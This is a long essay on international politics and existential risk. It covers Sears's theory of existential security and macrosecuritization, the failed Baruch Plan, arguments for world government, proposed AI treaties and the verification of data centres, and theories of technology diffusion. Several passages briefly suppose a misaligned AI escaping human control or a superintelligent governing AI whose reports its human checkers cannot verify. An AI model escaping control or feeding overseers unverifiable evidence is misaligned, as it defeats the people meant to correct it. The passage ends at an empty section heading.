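In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), Sears argued that humanity's ability to destroy itself is a material revolution in world politics. The weapons and other destructive forces of a period determine which ways of protecting people can work. For example, once cannon could knock down castle walls, a lord could no longer protect his land by retreating behind them, and kings who could afford artillery gained power. Sears thought that war, the balance of power and the nation-state are now badly matched to the dangers people face.

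The main reason is what he called survival interdependence, which means that no state can secure its survival alone. If smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia ruined harvests around the world, people could starve in countries that took no part, however strong their armies. The same goes for an AI system that escaped human control.

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, had already proposed a policy framework for threats that originate in human action and could cause at least the collapse of civilisation and at most human extinction. This excludes natural threats such as asteroids. He compared the framework with national security and with human security, the idea that individuals need protection from dangers such as hunger, disease and violence. According to the essay *Against security*, the United Nations promoted human security in a 1994 report whose categories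 included economic, food and health security.

| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose survival is at stake | The state | Individuals and communities | Humanity |
| What threatens it | Mainly other states and armed groups | Hunger, disease, violence and repression | Dangers of human making that could end civilisation |
| Who must act | The state and its armed forces | Governments, UN agencies and aid organisations | States together with global institutions |
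| Main means | Military strength and alliances | Development, public health and the protection of rights | Mutual restraint and resilience |

Sears thought that treating existential threats as matters of national security could make them worse, as when a government builds more nuclear weapons to feel safer. Human security has a different weakness, because a country could make steady progress on food, health and crime and still perish in a nuclear war.

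Sears also proposed identifying great powers by whether they could destroy humanity, rather than by their armies and economies, as scholars usually do. According to the abstract in his obituary, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he examined eight leading states for their part in nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only China, Russia and the United States qualified. The test works well for nuclear arsenals, which governments own and control, but less well for misaligned AI, because a company might build the system and no state would possess the capability once it had escaped.

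### Why great powers fail to act together

Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of all humanity rather than one state. Buzan and Wæver, who developed the idea, also applied it to other large groups, as when Cold War leaders called on people to defend "the free world". No world authority can declare an emergency for humanity, so Sears argued in his doctoral dissertation that whether macrosecuritization succeeds depends on the great powers.

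Sears described two ways of presenting a dangerous technology. Some people say it threatens everyone and states must restrain themselves together. Others say a rival threatens the nation, which must therefore get the technology first or keep its lead. He thought three conditions influence which view prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how powerful the domestic groups on each side are and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions lead the great powers to fear one another more than the shared danger.

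The attempt to control atomic energy, one of his three main cases, began before the bomb existed. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping to prevent an arms race, but they kept the project secret. After Hiroshima, many scientists campaigned for international control. In March 1946, advisers to the State Department proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants.

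Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June, telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). He had added a condition that no country could use a veto in matters of atomic control, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a lecture printed in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states first banning the bomb and destroying existing ones. On 1 July American forces tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll, and in August a new law stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own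 bomb in 1949.

All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. One country had the bomb and its main rival did not, and the alliance that had defeated Germany was breaking up. The scientists had less influence than officials who wanted to keep the American monopoly. Truman was only half persuaded by the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a scholar's summary of research that builds on Sears.

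Because all three conditions favored the same outcome, the case can't show which of them mattered. A realist could also explain the failure without mentioning how anyone described the bomb. Neither government trusted the other to follow if it disarmed first, and talk of national survival may have been more a result of that distrust than a cause.

Sears's second main case, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, was meant to show macrosecuritization succeeding, because the great powers agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether it should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. If it was a failure, agreement among the great powers is not enough for macrosecuritization to succeed, because one of them may be lying.

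Belfield also suggests that Sears could have counted the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a success. The United States and the Soviet Union limited those defences in 1972 largely because each wanted to be sure it could still retaliate. Both also had their own reasons to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that states can reduce a shared danger while acting mainly in their own interest, so Sears's contrast between humanity and the nation may be too sharp.

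### "We must win" and "we could all lose"

Sears's third main case was AI from 2014 onwards. The statements of 2023 can be read as attempts at macrosecuritization. The one-sentence statement on extinction named humanity as the referent object but proposed no particular measure, whereas the pause letter proposed one. Donald Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins is an example of securitization at the national level.

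The most direct application of the theory to AI is an unrefereed forum post from 2024. In it, a critic examines *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay arguing for an American lead. Aschenbrenner wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China and only one clearly referred to the risk that AGI poses to everyone.

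These counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but they are a crude measure of his argument. One chapter of the essay is about how to align superintelligence.

More importantly, the critic claims that such an essay can help create the race it describes. If officials accept that national survival depends on getting superintelligence first, they will race even if no rival is really competing. American scientists kept building the atomic bomb after it became clear that Germany would not have one, and in the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. For the same reason, the critic doubts that a lead would leave time for safety. Officials would have spent years thinking of AI as a contest, and they would have to stop thinking that way as soon as they were ahead.

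This reasoning assumes that the way people describe a technology influences what states do. If rivalry between the United States and China would produce a race whatever anyone wrote, a more careful essay would have changed little. One reader raised another objection in the comments, which is that Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could solve alignment within months if they had enough of a lead. If he is right, an American victory might protect everyone, at least from misaligned AI, and both ways of presenting the danger would support much the same policy.

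The critic also argues in the comments that even if macrosecuritization is unlikely to succeed, national securitization is more dangerous than ordinary politics. Governments regulate most technologies without declaring an emergency, and they can do the same for AI by setting technical standards, requiring tests of new models and imposing legal duties on companies.

The critic gives some reasons why AI might be easier to treat as a shared threat than the atomic bomb was. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give up something it already has, which was the main obstacle to agreement in 1946. A moratorium would directly affect far fewer people than deep cuts in carbon emissions. Several AI companies have also said publicly that their products could endanger humanity, which makes it harder for them to deny the danger later.

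### The reception after Sears's death

Sears defended his dissertation in October 2022 and planned to turn it into a book. On 15 March 2023 he presented his theory at the International Studies Association conference in Montreal, and the next day he died in a building fire there, aged 35. The pause letter appeared six days later. He therefore took no part in the debate that followed, which included most of the responses to his own work.

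That September the journal *Global Policy* published a forum in memory of Nathan Sears. Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) introduced its five contributions in *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* and said that his 2020 article was still the most cited in the journal's series for early-career researchers. Belfield wrote that Sears, before his death, had been proposing a paper on superintelligence and "doomsday machine" scenarios. Bernstein (2023) discussed contradictions within securitisation in *Existential security and the governance challenge*. Hobson and Corry worried that a powerful elite could claim to speak for humanity, a danger Sears himself had begun to recognise.

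Most later academic work that uses his ideas is about nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones applies existential security to the nuclear policies of the United States and its allies. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025), a conference paper, concerns the war in Ukraine and relations between NATO and Russia. Uchaev's *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) studies nuclear weapons and climate change, and criticizes existing research for not adequately explaining why attempts to macrosecuritize them have failed.

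The work most relevant to AI is *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, one of the discipline's main journals. It offers two reasons why states adopted nuclear weapons and have kept them. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about how dangerous it was, and by the time most recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around it. The bomb also seems to make major wars rarer, but if deterrence fails, the war would be far worse. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president who serves eight years faces a risk of about 8%, which may seem acceptable, but the risk over a century is about 63%.

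The article's summary suggests that AI might follow the same pattern. If alignment is a long and messy process, each new generation of models might carry a small risk and bring large profits, so there might never be an obvious moment to stop. This claim is more cautious than Sears's and does not require a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. It also gives governments a reason to act early, before companies and armies come to depend on systems they would later find too difficult to remove.

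### What could a government do with the concept?

Existential security changes how a government should weigh a gamble, although "protect humanity" is too vague to be a policy. Suppose that racing to build AGI would bring Americans 10 units of benefit, and that a catastrophe would do them 100 units of harm. A government that counts only Americans should race if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Americans are about one in 24 of the world's people, so if everyone suffered equally, the catastrophe would do humanity 2,400 units of harm. If only Americans benefited, a government that counted everyone should race only if the risk was below about 0.4%. When the risk is between about 0.4% and 10%, national and existential security therefore lead to opposite decisions, and counting future generations would widen that range.

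Above 10%, stopping is already in the government's national interest, so it needs no new concept. Below 10%, it needs a reason to value foreigners' lives as much as its voters' lives. Sears assumes that it should, but his framework gives it no incentive to do so. Lewis-Jones accepts this difficulty and concludes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national security. That is probably right about how governments behave, but it limits the concept to cases where the interests of humanity and the nation already overlap.

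The framework is also of little help when reducing one existential threat could worsen another. Intrusive inspection of data centres, for example, might reduce the risk from AI but worsen a crisis between nuclear powers. A government would still have to estimate both risks before choosing.

### Does the danger have to be real?

In securitization theory, politicians can securitize an imaginary danger, and researchers can study how they did it without deciding whether the danger is real. Similarly, a scholar who thinks misaligned AI is a fantasy could still use Sears's three conditions to explain why some governments talk about winning a race and others about a shared risk.

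Other parts of Sears's work depend on the danger being real. His claim that world politics has undergone a material revolution is about what weapons and machines can do, whatever people believe about them. Nuclear weapons may be enough to support that claim without AI. But he defines macrosecuritization failure, in a passage the forum post quotes, as a response by states that is too weak to reduce the danger and make humanity secure. By that definition, governments that ignored warnings about advanced AI failed only if it poses such a danger.

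Counting AI among the failures assumes that the warnings about it are true, which AI researchers still dispute. The theory can help explain why governments might ignore a true warning, but they might ignore a false one for the same reasons, so their inaction isn't evidence of whether the warnings are true.

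## The argument for world government, from the bomb to AI

Sears hoped that the great powers would act together to restrain themselves once they recognised a threat to everyone. Some scholars of nuclear weapons had already concluded that these powers would not, and that only a world government could remove the danger.

1. A technology exists that could end civilisation.
2. Under anarchy, states will not reliably give it up.
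3. Only an authority above states can make them give it up.
4. The world therefore needs such an authority.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted fourth premise, that the authority would be less dangerous than the technology. Someone can accept the other three and still prefer the risk of nuclear war to the risk of a world dictatorship that nobody could escape.

### From the Baruch Plan to a world state

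John Herz, who gave the security dilemma its name in 1950, argued that people had accepted the state's authority partly because its "hard shell" protected them, and that nuclear weapons had ended that protection. He hoped governments would come to treat human survival as a common interest, but he did not think world government was close.

Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist of the period, went further. In 1947 he warned that a world state might become a "totalitarian monster", but by 1960 the hydrogen bomb had convinced him that the world needed a world state, as Campbell Craig recounts in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*. Morgenthau thought that complete disarmament required a world government because any country could otherwise hide a few bombs. But neither superpower would accept a government stronger than itself while they were competing for power. The only other routes he saw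 were for the United States to disarm alone or to conquer the Soviet Union, so he settled for deterrence.

Craig, who teaches international relations at Cardiff University, defends the world state that Morgenthau never worked out in detail. He uses the theorist Alexander Wendt's definition, which requires a world state to have a monopoly of force, legitimacy among its subjects, sovereignty and the ability to act as a single body. Craig concentrates on the monopoly of force because without it a great power could defy the world government, which might cause the nuclear war that the government was meant to prevent.

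His main evidence is the Baruch Plan of 1946, the failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy. America's military chiefs said that even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating would not be enough. Their standard would be harder to meet today, because each of nine nuclear-armed states would have to trust eight others. If each of the eight were 99% certain to comply, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one would cheat.

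Stalin objected to who would run the system. Only the United States could have supplied the inspectors and the forces to back them up. Both governments also knew that the Soviet Union had begun its own atomic project, so by accepting the plan Stalin would have invited UN Security Council action that he could not veto. Craig concludes that the plan, whatever it was called, would have put the United States in charge of the world.

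Craig does not think deterrence is a permanent alternative to world government. In an interview with E-International Relations, he quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who said that deterrence would have to last until the death of the sun. Craig grants that world government looks impossible and would be dangerous, but says that anyone who rejects it should admit to being "OK with eventually exterminating ourselves".

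This argument overlooks that the annual risk could fall. Disaster is nearly certain in the long run if the risk stays constant, but not necessarily if it declines. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% this year and halves every twenty years, the total risk over all future time is only about 25%. Arms control and better warning systems might achieve such a decline without a world government, though nobody can guarantee that it will continue.

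### Deudney's republican alternative

Daniel Deudney agrees with Craig that nuclear weapons are incompatible with anarchy, but in *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that a world state would be a poor remedy because governments also kill their own citizens. People have sometimes escaped a murderous government by fleeing abroad, or been saved when a foreign army overthrew it. Under a world state, there would be no other country to flee to or to send an army.

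Deudney proposes a "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another and nobody rules them all. His model is the early United States, whose founders divided power between the states and a federal government with several branches. He thinks a world union could limit its own power more than any country has, because it would have no foreign enemies and so would not need the large army that ordinary governments can turn on their own people.

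Craig replies that Deudney wants a liberal union, which only the United States could lead. Russia and China would refuse to join, as Stalin did. The union would then have foreign enemies after all and have to stay armed. It could wait for those countries to become liberal, but that might never happen. Or the United States could try to build forces able to defeat their nuclear arsenals, which would risk the war everyone was trying to avoid.

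The objection is strong, but it also damages Craig's own proposal. If Moscow would reject a union led by Washington, Washington would presumably reject a world state it had to share with Moscow and Beijing. Craig says the great powers must compromise on a world state because anarchy threatens them all, but they faced the same threat during the Cold War and refused, and he does not explain what would change their minds.

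### The revival

In 2024 Deudney extended his theory to AI in "Bounding Superpowers", an essay he wrote with Devanshu Singh, one of his graduate students. *Isonomia Quarterly*, a magazine that exists partly to promote world government, published the essay. Its editor, Brandon Christensen, writes in *Why Isonomia Quarterly?* (2024) that the essay is about how constitutional republicanism can help solve the problem of superintelligence. He calls the magazine a public project rather than an academic one.

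Applied to AI, the principle of mutual restraint in *Bounding Power* would mean that no company or government could build or run a superintelligence alone. Suppose five governments must all approve each new system, and each has an independent 20% chance of approving a dangerous one. The chance that all five approve it is about one in 3,000. But requiring five approvals adds little protection if all five governments rely on the same faulty safety test.

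Others have made similar proposals for a single country or company. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, a January 2026 essay by the political economist Andy Hall, draws on the ancient historian Polybius, who thought Rome was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could block one another. Leicht's *Locked Down* argues that governments should divide control of advanced AI among intelligence agencies, civilian departments, legislators and outside bodies, so that responding to real security risks does not put all the power in one place.

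Matthew Rendall, who later co-wrote the article on the risks of an AI race, raised the possibility of world government by a machine in a book review, *Will we need a machine overlord after all?* (Rendall, 2024). The review cites a 2019 chapter by the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued that new technologies are giving small groups the means of mass destruction, which weakens every state's ability to keep order. Torres thought the only plausible way out was a world authority run by a friendly superintelligence. Torres accepted that people would first have to learn how to control such a machine, and treated this as a further reason to work on the problem.

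In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) treats AI as one of four dangers to the whole planet, alongside climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. He argues that countries can build a system of collective security gradually, as Western Europe moved from the aftermath of war in 1950 to the Maastricht Treaty about four decades later. He suggests that a powerful, democratic United Nations might seem plausible by 2075 and partly exist by 2150.

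For AI, that may be much too late, judging by the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Bess recommends interim measures to buy time, but if superintelligence arrives within a few decades, the world would have to rely mostly on them. An earlier manuscript of his, *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), has a chapter on AI as "an agent in its own right".

### A world state, an agency or a treaty

People who want international control of AI ask states to give up very different amounts of power.

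| | World state | Agency with powers of inspection | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states give up | Their most powerful weapons and the right to leave | Secrecy at the sites inspectors may enter | The activity they agree to stop |
| Who looks for cheating | The world state's own police | The agency's inspectors | Mainly each state's intelligence services |
| Who acts against a cheat | The world state, by force if necessary | Member states, after the agency reports | The other parties, for example with sanctions |
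| Nuclear example | None | International Atomic Energy Agency | The 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere |

Torres's machine-run authority belongs in the first column, and Bess's reformed United Nations would move towards it over several generations. *The AI power paradox* records that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called only for an agency, a global AI watchdog, in July 2023. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists similar proposals, including an International Artificial Intelligence Organization and a coordinating body under the G20.

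The best-known recent proposals are for treaties. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti 2026) calls for each country to ban superintelligence at home and for the parties to deter everyone else with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban. Miotti points out that people also thought nuclear non-proliferation was unrealistic, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But that may owe more to deterrence than to any treaty, and North Korea built a bomb despite sanctions.

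A 2025 statement also calls for a prohibition. Its signatories range from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The prohibition would last, in the wording reproduced in *The perpetual technological cage*, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A treaty on these lines would probably also need an agency to decide when those conditions had been met. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori proposes that states first agree to stop, and then allow any later attempt only under close supervision by all of them.

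Niall Ferguson proposes less than any of these. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, he calls on the AI companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also calls on the United States and China to use their joint lead to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only America had the bomb, and fears that China might try to take control of Taiwan's chip factories before its disadvantage grows.

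Ferguson thinks China needs an agreement now because it is behind. But he also writes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, which suggests otherwise. A government that is behind has reason to want its rival restrained, but also to fear that an agreement will make the gap permanent.

His plan would do more to address the threat from criminals than the risk of misalignment. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets five countries keep their weapons and tries to stop everyone else from getting them. A similar rule for AI would leave the most capable systems with the American and Chinese developers who are most likely to build something they cannot control.

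### Would states refuse to give up superintelligence?

States sometimes give up terrible weapons under anarchy. South Africa, for example, built six atomic bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Craig could answer that South Africa was not competing with another great power, and that removing the danger requires every nuclear state to disarm.

In one respect, states have less reason to hold on to superintelligence than to the bomb. A bomb is useful to its owner because it does nothing until the owner orders it to. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it is useless as a weapon, and a government that understood this would not need a world state to stop it from building one. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause out of self-interest.

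The premise still holds for a government that believes it can keep control of AI. Ferguson writes that the Trump administration postponed an order on voluntary safety reviews in May 2026 because the president did not want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. A government that will not make safety reviews compulsory for its own companies is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors unless its view of the risk changes.

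### Are data centres easier to watch than uranium?

Craig thinks only a world state could enforce disarmament because nuclear weapons are small and a few are enough. If superintelligence can be built only in enormous data centres, a treaty might be enough, because cheating would be hard to hide.

Miotti makes this case. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, mostly to Nvidia's designs, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite pictures to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. For now, AI chips may be easier to trace than uranium, which many countries can mine.

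But a satellite cannot show what the chips are doing. The same building can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden system the next. Inspectors can find out whether plutonium is missing by weighing it, but a similar check would not reveal that someone had copied a trained model, because the original stays in place.

The advantage may also disappear. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. The cost fell roughly 2.5-fold each year, partly because chips improved. If the number of chips needed for a given ability fell at the same rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in five years and about ten in ten years.

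A treaty that worked for its first five years might therefore fail in its tenth. ControlAI uses the figures to argue for banning superintelligence, not just new data centres. But once ten chips are enough, a ban needs inspectors in offices and spare rooms, and the authority that sends them starts to look like the world state Deudney fears. One of the original premises was that only a government above states can enforce a ban. AI may weaken that premise now but strengthen it later.

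### Private firms

Governments built the atomic bomb, but companies are building superintelligence, which makes the first steps easier. The US government could stop the leading American laboratories with an ordinary law, whereas no law could have stopped Stalin in 1946. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *The Three Filters*, Amadori expects governments to take over successful projects whatever the companies intended, which would turn a commercial race into one between states.

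The companies also raise a problem that theories of world government rarely considered. The idea of a Weberian state, Craig's name for one with a monopoly of force, rests on the assumption that its rivals are other armed governments, but a firm with a superintelligence might be stronger than the authority meant to regulate it. OpenAI's leaders had a similar worry. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk against a structure under which he could become a dictator, according to the version of Hall's essay at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

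Less dramatic forms of private power already exist. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), a commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that one company may train a model, own the computers it runs on and change the rules for its users without asking them. An international authority that bound only governments would leave many of those decisions to companies.

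Stalin's question about who would run the system also applies to AI. Forethought, the research group that studied AI-enabled coups, published an article arguing that American companies will probably develop superintelligence in American data centres. An international agency would then depend on American staff, companies and courts for much of its information. Miotti considers it a strength that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the chip supply. But Beijing might see an agency that relied on that supply chain to enforce its rules as another Baruch Plan.

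### When the authority depends on AI

A world authority would have to track chips, power use, software and research in every country. It would probably need AI to do this, and Rendall and colleagues mention help with monitoring arms control as one possible benefit of AGI. Software that flags unusual electricity use would pose little danger, but a superintelligent enforcer would be dangerous. The argument for having such an enforcer is also nearly circular, because people want the authority when they do not know how to control a superintelligence, and they could not safely put a superintelligence in charge of the authority until they knew how to control it.

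Torres's proposal avoids the circularity only if researchers solve the control problem first. A ban would still have some purpose, because a careless developer could build an uncontrolled system even if careful ones knew how to avoid it. But the authority could not protect anyone before the problem was solved, when the danger from misalignment would be greatest.

Dividing power may not help much if a governing AI is far more intelligent than the people checking it. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Courts, elections and auditors all rely on people recognizing when the government has done wrong. If the AI supplies the evidence and nobody can check it, any number of these safeguards could fail for the same reason.

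### Tyranny and the nuclear record

Craig takes the danger of tyranny seriously but thinks scholars should look for ways to prevent it instead of proposing weaker schemes that he believes cannot work. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the world state would prevent. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, some of whom might rebuild, and even a long tyranny might end, but nobody would be left to recover from human extinction. A world state that removed a 10% risk of extinction but carried a 20% risk of lasting tyranny would be worth having only to someone who thought extinction more than twice as bad as lasting tyranny.

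AI could make a tyranny last longer by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AGI to watch and control its citizens, and describe an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with their own AGI. A world government would risk the first outcome if it were too strong and would be unable to enforce a ban if it were too weak.

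Defenders of the present system can point out that there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. This is real but limited evidence that anarchy is survivable. If the risk of nuclear war had been 4% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only about 4%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 46%, so the record is compatible with a risk that few people would accept for another century.

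The record of nuclear peace is even less reassuring about misaligned AI. That peace has depended on leaders who controlled their weapons and feared retaliation, and an uncontrolled AI would remove the first condition and perhaps the second. No world state has ever existed, so estimates of how likely one is to become a tyranny have to rely on the history of national governments, which, unlike a world state, all had neighbours.

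## Diffusion and adoption capacity as a rival account of AI and power

The arguments for racing, for a treaty and for a world state mostly assume that whoever builds the most capable AI will soon become very powerful. Many scholars who study how technology affects states expect power to shift much more slowly. They argue that an invention changes the balance of power only once many people have learned to use it, which usually takes decades. Fearon, in RAND's collection, also doubted that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, but his reason was that nuclear retaliation would still protect them.

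### Ding on engineers and inventors

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, set out the economic version of this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) reports that the book attracted attention from Microsoft and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit. Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, while they are young. The theory implies that the decisive period is short and that the country that makes the breakthroughs gains the most.

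Ding thinks that general-purpose technologies matter more. These technologies keep improving and have uses in many industries, but the industries have to change how they work to get much benefit. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, he contrasted AI with electric cars, saying that advances in AI will change how companies make the cars but advances in the cars do little for AI. Ding argues that no country can monopolise the inventions in such a broad field, so the leader is the country whose firms use them most widely.

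Electricity shows why this takes so long. Factory owners at first replaced their central steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. They gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share reached half about two decades later.

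Reorganisation on this scale takes many competent people, so Ding writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". Engineering courses turn the methods of a few experts into standard practices that average firms can copy.

The years from 1870 to 1914 are a useful test because the two theories imply different leading economies. Germany led in the new science-based industries. By 1913 its firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Under leading-sector theory, Germany should have replaced Britain as the most productive economy, but the United States did. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which let American factories make interchangeable parts for products from sewing machines to farm equipment. By the early 1900s, American factories used roughly twice as much machinery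 per worker as British or German ones. American colleges did little world-leading research, but they trained many mechanical engineers.

This case counts against leading-sector theory, but it is harder to show that engineering education made the difference. The United States also had a huge domestic market, plentiful raw materials and high wages, which made machinery a good investment. Ding does not claim to explain all of national power. In a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that his chapter on Britain is about how technology helped it become the most productive economy, not why it became a great power.

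In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that China had a "diffusion deficit". He divided a global innovation index into measures of inventing technology and measures of spreading it. China's average world ranking for invention was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but its average for diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Ding also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He compared China to the Soviet Union of the 1970s, which spent heavily on research but struggled to spread the results through its economy.

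These figures date from 2020 and 2021. Ding also told the senators that Chinese language models were years behind foreign ones, but in June 2026 Mallaby put the gap at eight months. A smaller gap can be consistent with the theory, which gives less weight to who has the best model. But newer adoption figures would be needed to know whether China still has a deficit.

### Horowitz on what armed forces can absorb

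Ding said that his testimony had less bearing on military power. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is about how armed forces take up new ways of fighting. He argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required, which he calls financial intensity, depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian firms already make something similar. The Foreign Policy Research Institute summarises his concept of organisational capital as a force's ability to change its recruiting, training or operations.

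Nobody can observe organisational capital directly, so Horowitz used proxies, including spending on experiments and the time since a change of regime or a defeat in a major war, according to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies. He assumed that organisations become more rigid as they age.

Horowitz explained in CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010) that an innovation that needs expensive equipment helps countries that are already strong. One that needs a great deal of reorganisation can hurt them, because the routines that made them strong hinder the change. He gave Germany's defeat of France in 1940 as an example.

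Adopting the aircraft carrier required both money and reorganisation. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, as Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. But the navy was the world's best at using battleships, so it saw the carrier as a way to launch aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. According to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review in a military magazine, the Soviet navy had money and experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but it never built a carrier comparable to the American ones.

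Horowitz's statistical evidence is more disputed. He studied 233 terrorist groups and concluded that inflexible ones were less likely to take up suicide bombing. Critics replied in H-Diplo | ISSF, a scholarly forum, that after they corrected problems in the research design, the results no longer supported the theory. They accept that organisational obstacles have slowed the spread of drone warfare, so they dispute this test rather than the general idea.

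In 2018 Horowitz described two ways AI could affect the military balance. If armed forces could adapt commercial AI, the technology would spread quickly and being first would bring little advantage. If the most useful military systems came from defence research, or needed more computing power than most countries could afford, the leading powers would pull ahead. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expected AI's general-purpose character to limit the advantage of being first in most applications.

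In 2018 he mentioned Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence but left them aside, because he expected narrow AI to matter most to armed forces over the next two decades. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. This choice was reasonable at the time, but it depended on a forecast about AI, not on the theory of adoption. The forecast looks much too slow now that a single model can write fiction, prove theorems and break into computers.

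### Wang, Mallaby and the pace of harmful use

Dan Wang presents a related idea in *Breakneck* (2025), a book about China for general readers. He emphasises process knowledge, the practical skill people gain by making things and cannot fully write down. A country that invents a product but leaves others to manufacture it may therefore lose the ability to make the next one.

Mallaby, who attacked the "singularity delusion" in *Foreign Affairs*, described the obstacles to adoption inside companies in the interview that CFR reissued. A company has to decide whether it needs customers' consent for an AI system to process their data, and who is liable if something goes wrong. Its managers will fight over how to use the system. The country also needs enough data centres and electricity. Mallaby doubts that a very intelligent model could remove these obstacles by working out how to install itself,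 because people would still want to supervise it.

Mallaby was impressed by how Chinese companies apply AI, for example by using cameras to inspect the undersides of high-speed trains. Wang also considers China strong in manufacturing, whereas Ding found it weak in cloud computing and industrial software. They agree that using a technology matters more than inventing it, but that does not settle which country is ahead.

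Even if AI takes decades to transform hospitals and armies, other uses could spread faster, and it might improve cybercrime within months. Mallaby fears that a Chinese company will soon build a model that hacks as well as Anthropic's Mythos and publish its weights, so that any criminal can run it. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off hackers who used their models against targets in Mexico, but nobody can cut off a model that people have downloaded. Horowitz's theory explains why criminal use could spread fast, since a gang that downloads a free model needs little money and hardly has to reorganise.

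### From slow adoption to keeping control

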